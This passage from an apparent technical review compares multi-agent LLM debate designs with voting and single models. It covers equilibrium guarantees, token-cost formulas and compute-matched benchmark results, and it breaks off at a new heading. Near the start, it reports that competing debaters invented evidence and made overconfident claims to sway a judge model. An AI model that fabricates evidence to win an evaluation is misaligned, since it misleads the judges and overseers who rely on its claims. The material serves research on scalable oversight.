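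If both debaters know the right answer and can send any message, then in every equilibrium a debater is just as likely to win when it is wrong as when it is right. This is because, for any fixed judge, the game has the same moves and payoffs whichever answer is right, and all its equilibria have the same expected payoffs. Doubly-efficient debate avoids this because the judge can check a disputed step, so a false claim can lose where a true one would win. Chen, Niu and colleagues acknowledge earlier experiments in which competing debaters did help a judge.

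Debaters that favor agreement fail in another way, by dropping disagreements that could have changed a wrong verdict. As an alternative, Chen, Niu and colleagues propose ColMAD, a collaborative debate that in theory rewards each debater for the new information its message gives about the right answer. Calculating this reward would require knowing the answer, so in practice the system prompts debaters to quote evidence, fill in missing points, look for weaknesses in their own claims and report their confidence.

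Chen, Niu and colleagues also prove that collaborative debate is at least as good as consensus-seeking debate, which is at least as good as competitive debate. But this ranking compares the best equilibria of the first two designs with the worst equilibrium of competitive debate, so it doesn't show which design does best when agents reach a typical equilibrium.

In the main experiment, two models looked for mistakes in GPT-4's responses. The table gives F2 scores, which combine the share of mistakes a system finds with the share of its reports that are correct, giving more weight to finding mistakes. GPT-4o mini was one of the debaters and also the judge.

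| Other debater | GPT-4o mini alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.2 | 56.4 | 85.0 | 86.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.2 | 24.9 | 79.2 | 82.1 |
| Mistral Small | 82.2 | 34.0 | 75.0 | 79.2 |

Competing debaters invented evidence and made overconfident claims, while those seeking consensus often repeated each other almost word for word. Consensus-seeking debate still beat GPT-4o mini alone when its partner model was about equally good. In ten repeated runs with Llama as the partner, collaborative debate beat GPT-4o mini alone by only 1.4 points.

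Replacing GPT-4o mini with Llama as the judge, while keeping the same two debaters, raised the competitive debate score from 56.4 to 80.2. The collaborative score stayed at about 86. Some of the failure of competitive debate therefore comes from how easily a particular judge is misled.

### Guarantees compared

The table lists what the theorems establish under their own assumptions. For the zero-sum designs, it assumes debates of limited length.

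| Design | Stability | Uniqueness | Truthfulness | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC-SPGG | A subgame-perfect equilibrium exists | Yes, if contributing already pays for itself | None beyond the accuracy of the quality scores | One output per agent, in sequence |
| Consensus game | Average play approaches coarse correlated equilibria | None | None | About 0.2 seconds of updates, plus scoring the candidates |
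| Bayesian decoding game | Updates converge to an equilibrium | No, $n!$ equilibria before the penalty | None | Usually under 100 updates, plus scoring the candidates |
| Peer elicitation games | Strategies that stay near truthful reporting converge to a truthful equilibrium | No, reversed labels can earn the same | Honest reports maximise expected payment, but may be wrong | Every discriminator labels every answer, over repeated rounds |
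| LLM-Nash games | An equilibrium exists for finite lists of prompts | None | None | No stated limit |
| Debate before a judge (2018) | A zero-sum equilibrium exists | Expected payoffs only | Correct verdicts with optimal play and a reliable judge | Polynomial for the judge, possibly exponential for the debaters |
| Doubly-efficient debate | A zero-sum equilibrium exists | Expected payoffs only | The correct side can win with at least a stated probability | Stated time limits for the honest debater and the judge |
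| Prover-estimator debate | Depends on the stability of the argument | None | An honest debater can win if the argument is stable | Similar for the honest debater and its opponent |
| ColMAD | No proof of convergence | None | At the best equilibrium, an ideal judge does at least as well as without debate | No stated limit |

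## How many tokens does a debate use, and how can the number be cut?

Few theorems about these games bound the number of tokens a system uses, but the number is easy to calculate for an ordinary debate. In many debates, agents read more tokens from each other's answers than they write in their own.

### The bill for one question

Suppose $K$ agents debate for $T$ rounds, counting the one in which they answer alone as round 1. The question and instructions take $c$ tokens, and each answer takes $\ell$. The debate makes $KT$ calls to a model, and each call reads the prompt and writes an answer. In each of the $T-1$ later rounds, all $K$ agents also read $K-1$ answers from the previous round. The total is

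$$KT(c+\ell) + (T-1)K(K-1)\,\ell$$

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divides this total by $c+\ell$, the cost of one answer from a single model. The result is the number of independent samples that the same tokens would buy:

$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)\,r, \qquad r = \frac{\ell}{c+\ell}$$

For example, a debate with three agents, three rounds, a 200-token prompt and 300-token answers makes nine calls. The prompt and answer take 500 tokens per call, or 4,500 in total. Peers' answers are added to the inputs in rounds 2 and 3, 12 answers in all, which adds 3,600 tokens. The total is 8,100 tokens, as many as 16.2 single samples would use. Only 2,700 of those tokens are output.

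The bill is higher if every agent rereads the whole debate, including its own answers. Each agent then reads three answers in round 2 and six in round 3, and the equivalent number of samples is

$$k_{\text{full}} = KT + \tfrac{1}{2}K^2T(T-1)\,r$$

In the example this comes to 12,600 tokens, or 25.2 samples. For larger debates with the same prompt and answer lengths, the totals grow quickly:

| Agents | Rounds | Samples, reading only the last round | Samples, rereading everything |
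|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 9.6 | 11.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 16.2 | 25.2 |
| 3 | 5 | 29.4 | 69.0 |
| 5 | 3 | 39.0 | 60.0 |
| 9 | 3 | 113.4 | 172.8 |

Adding agents uses many more tokens under both rules because each agent reads all the others. Each extra round adds the same number of tokens if agents read only the previous round, but more tokens than the round before if they reread everything.

Real debates can use a different number of tokens than these formulas give. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's debates, which had five agents and three rounds, an average question took 13,250 input tokens and 6,321 output tokens, equal to about 22 samples. The formula would give about 34 samples if every answer had the average length of 421 tokens and every agent read its peers' answers in full. Later answers may have been shorter, or agents may have read only part of them, so counting tokens from a log is safer than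 estimating them.

### Calls, money and time

The size of a debate relative to one sample depends on the unit. Counting model calls gives nine, but ignores input tokens. Measuring by price gives a ratio between those for calls and total tokens, because developers usually charge less for input tokens than for output tokens. If an input token costs a fifth as much as an output token, the debate's 5,400 input tokens cost as much as 1,080 output tokens, and one sample costs as much as 340 output tokens.

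| Measure | Debate | Equivalent single samples |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 9 | 9 |
| Tokens, reading only the last round | 8,100 | 16.2 |
| Tokens, rereading everything | 12,600 | 25.2 |
| Price in output tokens, reading only the last round | 3,780 | 11.1 |
| Price in output tokens, rereading everything | 4,680 | 13.8 |

These differences can make the method that uses fewer tokens more expensive. A vote over 12 samples uses 6,000 tokens, compared with 8,100 for the debate, but it costs as much as 4,080 output tokens, compared with 3,780 for the debate.

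Ranking the methods by time can give yet another order. Suppose each answer takes ten seconds and reading takes no time. If the hardware can run all the calls in a round at once, the 12-sample vote takes ten seconds and the debate takes 30, because no agent can start a round until its peers have finished the previous one. In practice, each round also lasts as long as its slowest agent takes. On a machine that runs one call at a time, the vote takes 120 seconds and the debate takes 90.

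Prompt caching also affects the price. A service can store text it has recently processed and charge less when another call begins with the same text, which favours debates that keep adding to one shared transcript. Suppose cached input costs a tenth of the normal input price and all agents have the same instructions. When agents reread everything, at best all but 2,000 of the debate's 9,900 input tokens are cached, and the price falls from 4,680 to 3,258. When agents read only their peers' last answers, each one reads a different selection. If the service can reuse only the prompt, the price falls only from 3,780 to 3,492. Rereading everything is then 7% cheaper, even though it uses 56% more tokens. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore suggests reporting any price-weighted total next to the raw counts.

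Newer models often write long intermediate reasoning before they answer. If peers see only the final answers, these thinking tokens add to the length of each call but not to the amount the agents read. With 3,000 thinking tokens per call, a single sample in the example takes 3,500 tokens and the debate takes 35,100, which is equivalent to about ten samples, compared with 16 without thinking tokens. Reading peers' answers adds 11% to the tokens the nine calls would otherwise use, down from 80%.

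### When reading leaves less room for thinking

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, study what happens when reading and reasoning compete for the same tokens. Each agent has a window of $W$ tokens. The question and fixed instructions take $q$ of them, and each message from a peer takes $m$. In a group of $n$ agents, the room left for an agent's own reasoning is

$$g(n) = W - q - (n-1)\,m$$

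An agent with too little room can't finish its solution, while one with plenty gains nothing from more. Nguyen and colleagues describe this with an S-shaped curve:

$$\beta(g) = p_{\max}\,\frac{g^{\kappa}}{g^{\kappa}+g_0^{\kappa}}$$

Here $\beta$ is the agent's accuracy, $p_{\max}$ is its accuracy with unlimited room, $g_0$ is the room at which it reaches half of $p_{\max}$, and $\kappa$ sets how steep the curve is.

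A vote succeeds when the right answer gets more votes than the most popular wrong one. If a share $c_w$ of an agent's mistakes fall on that wrong answer, the right answer's edge is

$$\delta = \beta - (1-\beta)\,c_w$$

When $\delta$ is negative, the wrong answer is the more likely one, and extra votes make the group more likely to choose it. When it is positive, extra votes help. With a correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, the predicted best group size is the one that maximises

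$$S(n) = \delta(n)\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+\rho(n-1)}}$$

The fraction under the square root is the effective number of voters from *Learning from Self-Debate*. Adding an agent raises this number but leaves every agent with $m$ fewer tokens for reasoning. An intermediate group size is optimal whenever some larger group outperforms a single agent.

For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the predicted optimum is 4.9 agents. The published measurements reproduce this number for a window of 2,000 tokens, with 192 tokens for the question and instructions, 320 for each message, an error correlation of 0.36 and a $c_w$ of about 0.4:

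| Agents | Room for reasoning | Accuracy of one agent | Edge $\delta$ | Effective voters | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,808 tokens | 87.4% | 0.82 | 1.0 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 1,168 tokens | 87.4% | 0.82 | 1.7 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 528 tokens | 86.8% | 0.82 | 2.0 | 1.17 |
| 6 | 208 tokens | 16.8% | −0.16 | 2.1 | −0.24 |

The model's median solution on these problems is 264 tokens long, so adding a fifth agent has almost no downside, but adding a sixth leaves most agents without enough tokens to finish. Even with unlimited tokens, correlated errors would keep the effective number of voters below 2.8.

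This method finds a group size without running any debates. Nguyen and colleagues capped a single agent's output at seven lengths between 64 and 4,096 tokens, fitted the curve, and estimated the correlation from independent answers. Testing every combination of group size and window with real debates used 49 times as many input tokens and 11 times as many output tokens. With small calibration budgets, the sizes the formula chose came within 1.4 percentage points of the best possible choice on average, while always using one agent fell 4.1 points short and always using the largest group fell 26.8.

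#### Voting in 980 settings

Nguyen and colleagues also compared debate with self-consistency in 980 settings, covering five models, four tasks, seven windows and seven group sizes. Self-consistency matched or beat debate in 93% of them. It was significantly better in 57%, debate was significantly better in 0.5%, and the difference was not significant in the rest. Debate made twice as many calls as self-consistency because its agents had one round of revision.

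Nobody would choose many of those settings, such as eight agents in a window of 1,200 tokens. Across all group sizes, self-consistency averaged 69.3% and debate 55.0%, compared with 64.5% for a single agent. With the group size that was best for debate in each window, self-consistency scored 69.4% and debate 67.8%. The gap also depends on the window size. At 1,200 tokens it averaged 42 points, or about 14 after excluding groups left with only the minimum of 64 tokens for reasoning. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the gap was under one point at 6,000 tokens and stayed within the noise up to 32,000.

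Debate can win only if reading peers' answers raises an agent's accuracy by more than losing room lowers it. With five agents in the example above, reading would have to add 0.6 points to the agent's maximum accuracy. With six, no improvement could be large enough. Whether reading helps seems to depend on the model. When Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect of reading one peer's answer with the room held fixed, Falcon3-7B gained 2.3 points on GSM8K and 4.1 on MMLU-Pro, while Qwen2.5-7B lost 2.0 and 3.8.

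A weakness of the theory is that it gives agents the reduced space in the context window even for their first answers, when they have no other agents' answers to read. If agents could use the full window in the first round, the debate would start with the same vote as self-consistency, and only its revisions could make it do worse.

The optimum also disappears if reading doesn't reduce the number of tokens left for reasoning, for instance when a user limits only output tokens. Under the formula, the largest available group is then best. $W$ is a limit for each agent, so larger groups still use more tokens in total, and the predicted optimum is not the best group size for a fixed sum of money.

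Raising a model's token limit doesn't help if the model stops well before reaching it. When Nguyen and colleagues let a single agent write up to 8,192 tokens, the two models they tested this way stopped after about 275 tokens on GSM8K and 535 on MMLU-Pro. Debating groups scored between 0.2 and 9.9 points higher than the single agent, but self-consistency matched that gain without any exchange between agents. All five models in the study had 12 billion parameters or fewer and wrote short solutions. A model that reasons for thousands of tokens would reach even much higher token limits.

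### Debating only uncertain questions

A system can save tokens by skipping the debate when the model is confident in its first answer. Yoa and colleagues built LASE (Leader-Adaptive Structured Engagement), in which one agent, the leader, answers first. The system then checks the probabilities the model gave the tokens of its final answer. If any token had a low probability, or if the model spread its probability over many alternatives at any point, the leader consults a peer that challenges its answer, and then revises. If it is still uncertain, it consults a second peer that supports its reasoning, and possibly an expert.

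The average cost is the leader's answer plus the cost of an exchange multiplied by how often one takes place. If an answer takes 700 tokens, an exchange adds 2,000, and one question in five needs one, the average is 1,100 tokens. Yoa and colleagues compared LASE with a vote over seven samples and with two-round debates among three agents:

| Problems and model | One agent | Vote of seven | Debate | LASE |
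|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.0%, 700 tokens | 86.4%, 5,200 | 74.8%, 11,800 | 87.2%, 1,100 |
| MATH-500, GPT-4.1 mini | 73.0%, 1,000 tokens | 73.8%, 7,300 | 73.8%, 16,100 | 74.2%, 1,800 |
| Hardest MATH problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55.7%, 1,000 tokens | 56.7%, 7,400 | 56.0%, 20,300 | 57.1%, 1,800 |
| Hardest MATH problems, GPT-4.1 mini | 79.8%, 1,600 tokens | 84.7%, 11,700 | 86.4%, 29,100 | 86.6%, 2,600 |

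LASE used about a tenth as many tokens as debate and a quarter as many as the vote. This saving is a firmer result than its lead in accuracy over the vote, which is small. On MATH-500 with Gemini, the lead was four problems out of 500, and LASE scored between 86.6% and 87.2% when the order of the peers was random.

GPT-4.1 mini alone unexpectedly scored higher on the hardest problems (79.8%) than on MATH-500 (73.0%), which mixes easy and hard ones. A difference in how the programs extracted or graded answers might explain this, and could also affect the comparison between methods.

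The approach depends on the model's confidence being a good guide to whether its answer is correct. Among 2,000 test answers from the two models, 85.5% were correct when the least likely answer token had a probability of at least 99%, compared with 50.9% when that probability was below 50%. Confidence is therefore a useful signal, but about one in seven of the most confident answers was wrong, and LASE accepts such answers without consulting other agents unless the second check flags them. LASE also needs access to token probabilities, which not every commercial service provides.

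Yoa and colleagues prove that selective debate improves on the leader's own accuracy. The gain is at least the share of uncertain questions, times the chance that a consulted peer has a good answer, times the improvement from reading it. With values of 20%, 50% and 30 percentage points, the minimum gain would be three points. But the proof assumes that debate doesn't lower the leader's accuracy, on average, when no peer has a good answer, which excludes the main way debate does harm.

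Selective debate and voting can be combined. Five independent runs of LASE followed by a vote scored 88.0% on MATH-500 using 5,400 tokens, while the ordinary vote scored 86.4% using 5,200.

### Stopping on agreement or deadlock

Agreement between two agents is another possible signal, and it requires no access to probabilities. *HCP-MAD* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts with two different models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-32B, which answer separately. If their answers match, the system stops. Otherwise the models criticise each other's reasoning for up to four rounds in the standard setup.

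The system also ends the debate early if it stops making progress, which it recognises by two patterns. In an exchange, one agent switches from answer A to B while the other switches from B to A. In a deadlock, both repeat their previous answers and still disagree. After two exchanges or two deadlocks in a row, other agents vote. Some solve the question from scratch, and their votes count for more if they are unanimous. The rest review a summary of the debate.

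On MMLU, most questions never reached the debate:

| Where the question ended | Share of questions | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers agreed | 80.1% | 92.2% | 980 |
| Debate between the two models | 14.3% | 64.3% | 5,695 |
| Vote by additional agents | 5.6% | 62.2% | 6,736 |

The models initially disagreed on a fifth of the questions, and those questions used about 60% of all the tokens. When the system continued the debate after the models had agreed, token use doubled from 1,977 to 3,951 per question, while accuracy stayed at about 86.3%. When it ignored exchanges and deadlocks, token use rose to 2,753 per question and accuracy hardly changed.

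Across six benchmarks, HCP-MAD averaged 82.5% accuracy with 2,137 tokens per question. Standard debate scored 79.0% with 6,111 tokens using only Qwen, and 77.7% with 7,413 using only Llama, so HCP-MAD used 65% to 71% fewer tokens. Self-consistency with Qwen used even fewer, 1,376, but scored 78.1%.

Much of the gain in accuracy may come from using two different models. When Liu and colleagues replaced them with identical models, accuracy on MMLU fell from 86.3% to 82.8%. The paper doesn't report the accuracy of a simple vote among samples from both models, which would show how much the debate itself adds. HCP-MAD can't catch mistakes that both models share, because it returns answers they agree on at once without checking them. On MMLU, 7.8% of those answers were wrong.

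An even simpler rule is to stop every debate after the first round and take a vote. In the logs of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's five-agent debates, this would have cut token use by 78% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, with a margin of error from a 5.1-point loss to a 3.4-point gain.

### Fewer links and shorter messages

Once a debate is under way, agents read fewer tokens if they see fewer answers or if the answers are shorter. With the earlier prompt and answer lengths, a three-round debate between five agents uses as many tokens as 39 samples if each agent reads all the others' answers, and as many as 21 if each reads only one neighbour's.

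LASE goes further because only the leader reads its peers' messages to revise, and it consults one peer at a time. Yoa and colleagues show that the number of messages read therefore grows with the number of consultations and doesn't depend on how many agents are available. In a fully connected debate, it grows with the square of the number of agents. Their experiments don't separate this saving from the saving from skipping debate on confident answers. HCP-MAD's debate stage is also sparse, but because it has only two participants. Liu and colleagues found that adding more debaters left accuracy about the same but raised token use substantially.

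Sparser links between agents can also improve accuracy by slowing the spread of a popular mistake, as when Estornell and Liu gave agents only a varied selection of answers to read. But they can also stop a correct answer from reaching the agents that need it.

Shorter messages also reduce how much agents read. In the three-agent example, suppose each agent adds a 50-token summary to each of its answers in rounds 1 and 2, and its peers read only the summaries. Reading falls from 3,600 tokens to 600 and writing the summaries adds 300, so the total drops from 8,100 to 5,400. However, a summary that leaves out the reasoning may make it harder for peers to find a mistake.

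Neither method can bring token use below what the calls themselves require. Even if agents could read each other's messages without using any tokens, nine calls would use as many tokens as nine samples. Reducing that number requires fewer agents, rounds or debates.

In the theory of Nguyen and colleagues, shorter messages also leave more room for reasoning. If messages took 100 tokens instead of 320 in the Qwen example, the optimal group would grow from about five agents to about 13. But the effective number of voters would rise only from 2.0 to 2.4, because the agents would still make many of the same mistakes and most of the added votes would be redundant.

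### Exchanging internal states

Agents could avoid some of this work by exchanging internal states, the numbers a model computes when it processes text, instead of the text. A model stores these numbers for every token so that it doesn't have to process earlier text again. Prompt caching reuses them when two calls begin with the same words. Exchanging them would extend this reuse to messages that one agent sends another.

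If agents still wrote their answers as text but read them as stored states, the example debate would use 4,500 tokens instead of 8,100. If they also did their intermediate work without turning it into words, only the last round's answers would have to be text, and written output would drop from 2,700 tokens to 900. The model would still have to compute each unwritten step, so a token count would overstate the saving. Time or total computation would be a better measure.

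The states are much larger than the text. Llama 3.1 8B stores about 128 kilobytes for each token at its usual precision, so a 300-token answer takes up about 39 megabytes, compared with roughly one kilobyte as text. The method therefore suits agents on the same machine better than agents that communicate over a network. The agents must also have compatible internal representations, as copies of one model do. Different models would need a trained component to translate between them, and the method doesn't work with services that return only text. People also can't read the exchanged numbers, which makes it harder to find out why a group settled on a wrong answer.

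## At equal cost, does debate beat a single model?

Given the same resources, debate has usually tied with or lost to a single model, and the exceptions are small. Many papers report large gains because they compare debate with one short answer. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger and less familiar numbers. One short answer was right 25.6% of the time, while a vote among ten copies that had debated was right 58.8% of the time. When ten copies instead revised their own answers without seeing the others, the vote was right 61.0% of the time, and the whole process used less than a third as many tokens as debate.

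Debate gives a model more attempts, more room to reason, and other agents' answers to read. Comparing debate with a single short answer therefore measures the combined effect of all three.

### Which baseline can settle the question

In PACE, short for Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six resources that a comparison could match: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, the number of independent answers, and calls to outside tools. Two systems can rarely match on all six. For the earlier debate with three agents and three rounds, an equally expensive vote could have anywhere from 9 to 25 samples, depending on the measure. Researchers should therefore choose the resources to match before they see any results. What a comparison can establish then depends on which system used more of them:

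- To support a gain from exchange, debate must beat a baseline that used at least as much of every chosen resource.
- To rule out a gain, it is enough that a baseline that used no more did at least as well.

Suppose a debate uses 8,100 tokens and scores 80%. If a vote also scores 80% with 5,000 tokens, that rules out a gain from debate, apart from statistical noise. If the vote scores 78% with 5,000 tokens, we can't tell whether debate is better, because another 3,100 tokens might have raised the vote's score by two points. Even when the evidence supports a gain, it shows only that debate beat that baseline, and another way of using one model might do better.

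PACE also splits debate's lead over a single answer into two parts:

$$p_{\text{debate}} - p_{\text{one}} = \underbrace{\big[f - p_{\text{one}}\big]}_{\text{extra computation}} + \underbrace{\big[p_{\text{debate}} - f\big]}_{\text{coordination}}$$

Here $p_{\text{debate}}$ and $p_{\text{one}}$ are the accuracies of the debate and of one answer, and $f$ is the best accuracy that a system without communication could reach with the debate's resources. Nobody can measure $f$ exactly, so researchers usually use the accuracy of a vote instead. In the experiments of Choi and colleagues, two-round debate beat one answer by 4.5 points on average, with sampling adding 7.6 points and coordination subtracting 3.1. The true loss from coordination is at least 3.1 points, because $f$ is at least as high as the vote's accuracy.

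### Debate against nine samples

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared debate with voting using the same number of answers. In each debate, three copies of a model answered over three rounds, producing nine answers, while each vote used nine independent answers. The study covered 23 open models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters, using 100 questions per task. The table gives average accuracy on the four tasks that a program can grade.

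| | One answer | Debate | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate beat a single answer by three to seven points wherever the task left room for improvement. It lost to the vote by 2.3 points on common sense, and the other three differences were indistinguishable from zero. Debate and the vote generated almost the same number of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many in total because its agents also read each other's answers. It also took 1.6 times as long.

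Exchanging answers did correct some mistakes. In a separate test with ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after agents read each other's answers once, then stayed level through the fifth round. But extra independent answers can improve accuracy by a similar amount, which is why debate's gain in the main experiment disappeared when it was compared with nine samples.

Debate also didn't beat voting when the models were different. For 80 teams of three different models, debate averaged 88.4% and a vote over nine answers from the same models averaged 89.4%. Giving copies of one model contrasting personas lowered debate's average on the four tasks from 84.4% to 81.9%.

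Ferreira and colleagues also found an error that had made debate look worse than it was. Some debates exceeded the serving software's context window, and the software cut off text without warning. After they fixed this, debate's average deficit against voting fell from 1.8 points to about zero. Studies that don't check for cut-off text may therefore underestimate debate.

### Matching total tokens

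Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compared debate with voting at equal total tokens, using the five-agent debates on MMLU-Pro described earlier. Debate scored 56.7% with 19,571 tokens per question, and a vote over 16 samples scored 58.1% with 13,982. Voting led by an estimated 1.5 points, with a 95% interval from 6.5 points in favour of voting to 3.5 in favour of debate. The experiment used only 250 questions, so a small advantage for debate remains possible, but one larger than 3.5 points is unlikely.

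In a control, agents read messages about unrelated questions instead of their peers' answers. They scored 55.0% using almost the same number of tokens, so the content of the messages added at most about 1.7 points, a difference within the noise.

The experiment also tested mixture-of-agents, in which several copies of a model answer independently and further calls combine their answers. A two-layer version scored 7.2 points below the vote at equal tokens, a clearer deficit than debate's.

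Debate beat voting when agents had different evidence. Five agents had to choose among four candidates. All of them saw four criteria that favoured a wrong candidate, and each saw two of six further criteria that favoured the right one. Debate chose correctly 18.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a vote over 30 samples that used about the same number of tokens. But debate still scored below random guessing (25%) and debate with unrelated messages (24.8%). A single agent that saw all the evidence scored 92.5% with 777 tokens, about 3% of what the debate used.

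#### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also applied PACE to 516 multi-agent configurations from nine published studies, including designs other than debate. In 123 comparisons, a multi-agent system beat a single answer and the study also reported a sampled baseline. In 53 of these, the system was no longer ahead when compared with that stronger baseline, although most of those 53 leads over a single answer were already within the noise.

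Multi-agent systems were on average 4.2 points less accurate than baselines with several samples or a matched budget, and they did no better than the baseline in 74% of comparisons. Under the PACE rule, 51 configurations beat a suitable baseline, 356 did not, and 109 comparisons were inconclusive.

These averages describe nine selected papers, not the whole field. Six of the nine are sceptical audits, and one paper supplies 180 of the 516 configurations. The average difference favours the single model in all eight studies with sampled or matched baselines, but in the study with matched thinking tokens, leaving out one design changes the average from −0.7 points to +0.2.

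### Revising alone

A vote over short answers is not always the strongest use of a single model. Bertalanič and Fortuna compared three ways for ten copies of a model to revise their answers over three rounds. In debate, each agent read the other nine agents' answers and shortened reasoning. In self-correction, each agent saw only its own previous answer. In the third, each agent read other agents' reasoning about unrelated problems. All three ended with a vote, so "self-correction" here also involves ten agents, each working separately. The table also includes one agent with ten times the usual output limit and a prompt to check its work.

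| | One short answer | One longer answer | Debate | Self-correction | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 43.5% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 18.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% | 40.0% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 66.7% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
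| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0% | 46.7% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

MMLU-Hard contains MMLU questions from five difficult subjects, such as college physics. In all six comparisons, debate used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-correction and scored lower, although the score differences for Llama could be due to chance. When the researchers made Qwen's text more random, debate led on MMLU-Hard by 61.7% to 60.0%, but that difference could also be due to chance.

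On GSM-Hard, at least one of Qwen's ten first answers was right on only 39.7% of the problems, so no vote over those answers could have scored higher. Debate between Qwen agents reached 58.8%, but self-correction also exceeded 39.7% without any exchange between agents. The first prompt limited answers to four lines, so the agents may simply have needed more room to work. Using a vote over these short answers as the baseline would have greatly overstated the benefit of debate.

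On MMLU-Hard, a single longer answer from Qwen used 619 tokens and scored six points higher than the debate, which used 17,401. But on GSM-Hard, Ministral's longer answers were less accurate than its short ones.

Debate made agents agree more without making them more accurate. On MMLU-Hard, 90.1% of Qwen's agents gave the most common answer after debate, compared with 81.7% after self-correction. But agreement fell among Ministral's agents on GSM-Hard, where an agent that had the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading its peers' responses.

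The output limit can also distort such results. With a limit of 350 tokens on MMLU-Hard, 82.2% of Ministral's final-round debate outputs ended before reaching an answer. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens cut debate's deficit from 26.3 points to 3.3. The output limit can't explain Ministral's collapse on GSM-Hard, where almost every output contained an answer.

### Matching thinking tokens

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, matched the limit on thinking tokens. Their single agent spends the whole budget on one line of reasoning. The multi-agent designs divide it:

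- **Sequential:** a planner splits the question into steps, and each agent passes its result to the next.
- **Subtask-parallel:** agents solve separate parts of the question at the same time.
- **Parallel roles:** two agents solve the question, one extracts facts and one looks for pitfalls.
- **Debate:** two agents answer, each criticises the other's answer and improves it, and a judge picks the better result.
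- **Ensemble:** several agents answer independently, and a judge picks one answer.

The questions came from two datasets, FRAMES and MuSiQue, and require finding several facts in sequence, such as a film's director, then the director's birthplace, then the river that runs through it. The four models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-30B and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The table gives average accuracy across the models and datasets.

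| Thinking budget | Single agent | Debate | Parallel roles | Sequential | Subtask-parallel | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 36.3% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% | 36.5% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 38.1% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% | 39.8% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% | 41.7% | 38.6% | 39.6% | 41.1% |
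| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 42.3% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.0% |

The single agent has the best average at every budget except 100 tokens, which is too little for useful reasoning. At 10,000 tokens, three of the multi-agent designs average within a point of the single agent. These averages combine models with different results, so the next table compares the single agent with debate separately for the open models (Qwen and DeepSeek) and for Gemini.

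| Thinking budget | Open models, single | Open models, debate | Gemini, single | Gemini, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26.3% | 28.4% | 31.8% | 45.6% |
| 500 | 32.5% | 28.7% | 45.5% | 47.4% |
| 1,000 | 34.2% | 29.1% | 49.4% | 48.4% |
| 2,000 | 34.8% | 31.1% | 49.5% | 49.6% |
| 5,000 | 35.1% | 32.1% | 50.2% | 51.9% |
| 10,000 | 35.2% | 32.2% | 50.1% | 51.8% |

With the open models, the single agent led by at least three points at every budget of 500 tokens or more. With Gemini, debate matched or beat the single agent at every budget except 1,000 tokens. Debate led most consistently with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, where it beat the single agent at all six budgets and scored 47.0% to the single agent's 41.9% at 5,000 tokens. With the same model on FRAMES at 10,000 tokens, the ensemble scored 71.9% and parallel roles 71.8%, compared with 69.2% for the single agent.

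#### A budget is not a token count

The budgets are upper limits, and the single agent often stopped well before reaching them. On MuSiQue with a limit of 10,000, a single DeepSeek agent used 724 thinking tokens and scored 41.7%, while DeepSeek debates used 2,506 and scored 36.0%. By the PACE rule, this is stronger evidence against debate than a comparison at equal token use would be, because the single agent scored higher with fewer tokens.

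The same imbalance weakens the evidence for debate on Gemini. Google describes Gemini's thinking budget as a guide rather than a strict limit, and Tran and Kiela found that the reported token counts didn't match the visible reasoning text. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue and a budget of 100 tokens, the visible reasoning was an estimated 177 tokens for the single agent and 731 for debate. With a budget of 10,000, the reported counts were 1,687 and 4,390, but the visible text was only about 359 and 1,686. Debate appears to have used more tokens at both budgets, so its lead could come from extra reasoning.

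To test this, they told the single agent to consider several interpretations of the question before answering. At the 10,000-token budget, the prompt raised its average on Gemini from 50.1% to 51.1%, closing more than half of the gap with debate. It generally didn't help the open models.

The comparison has other limits. The debaters saw only each other's final answers, so they couldn't check the reasoning behind them. Each model also graded its own system's answers, and none of the baselines was an ordinary majority vote. Small score differences are also hard to interpret. When the researchers had the MuSiQue questions thoroughly reworded without changing their meaning, Gemini 2.5 Flash's single-agent score rose from 33.1% to 35.8%, more than many of the gaps between systems.

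### Do messages lose information?

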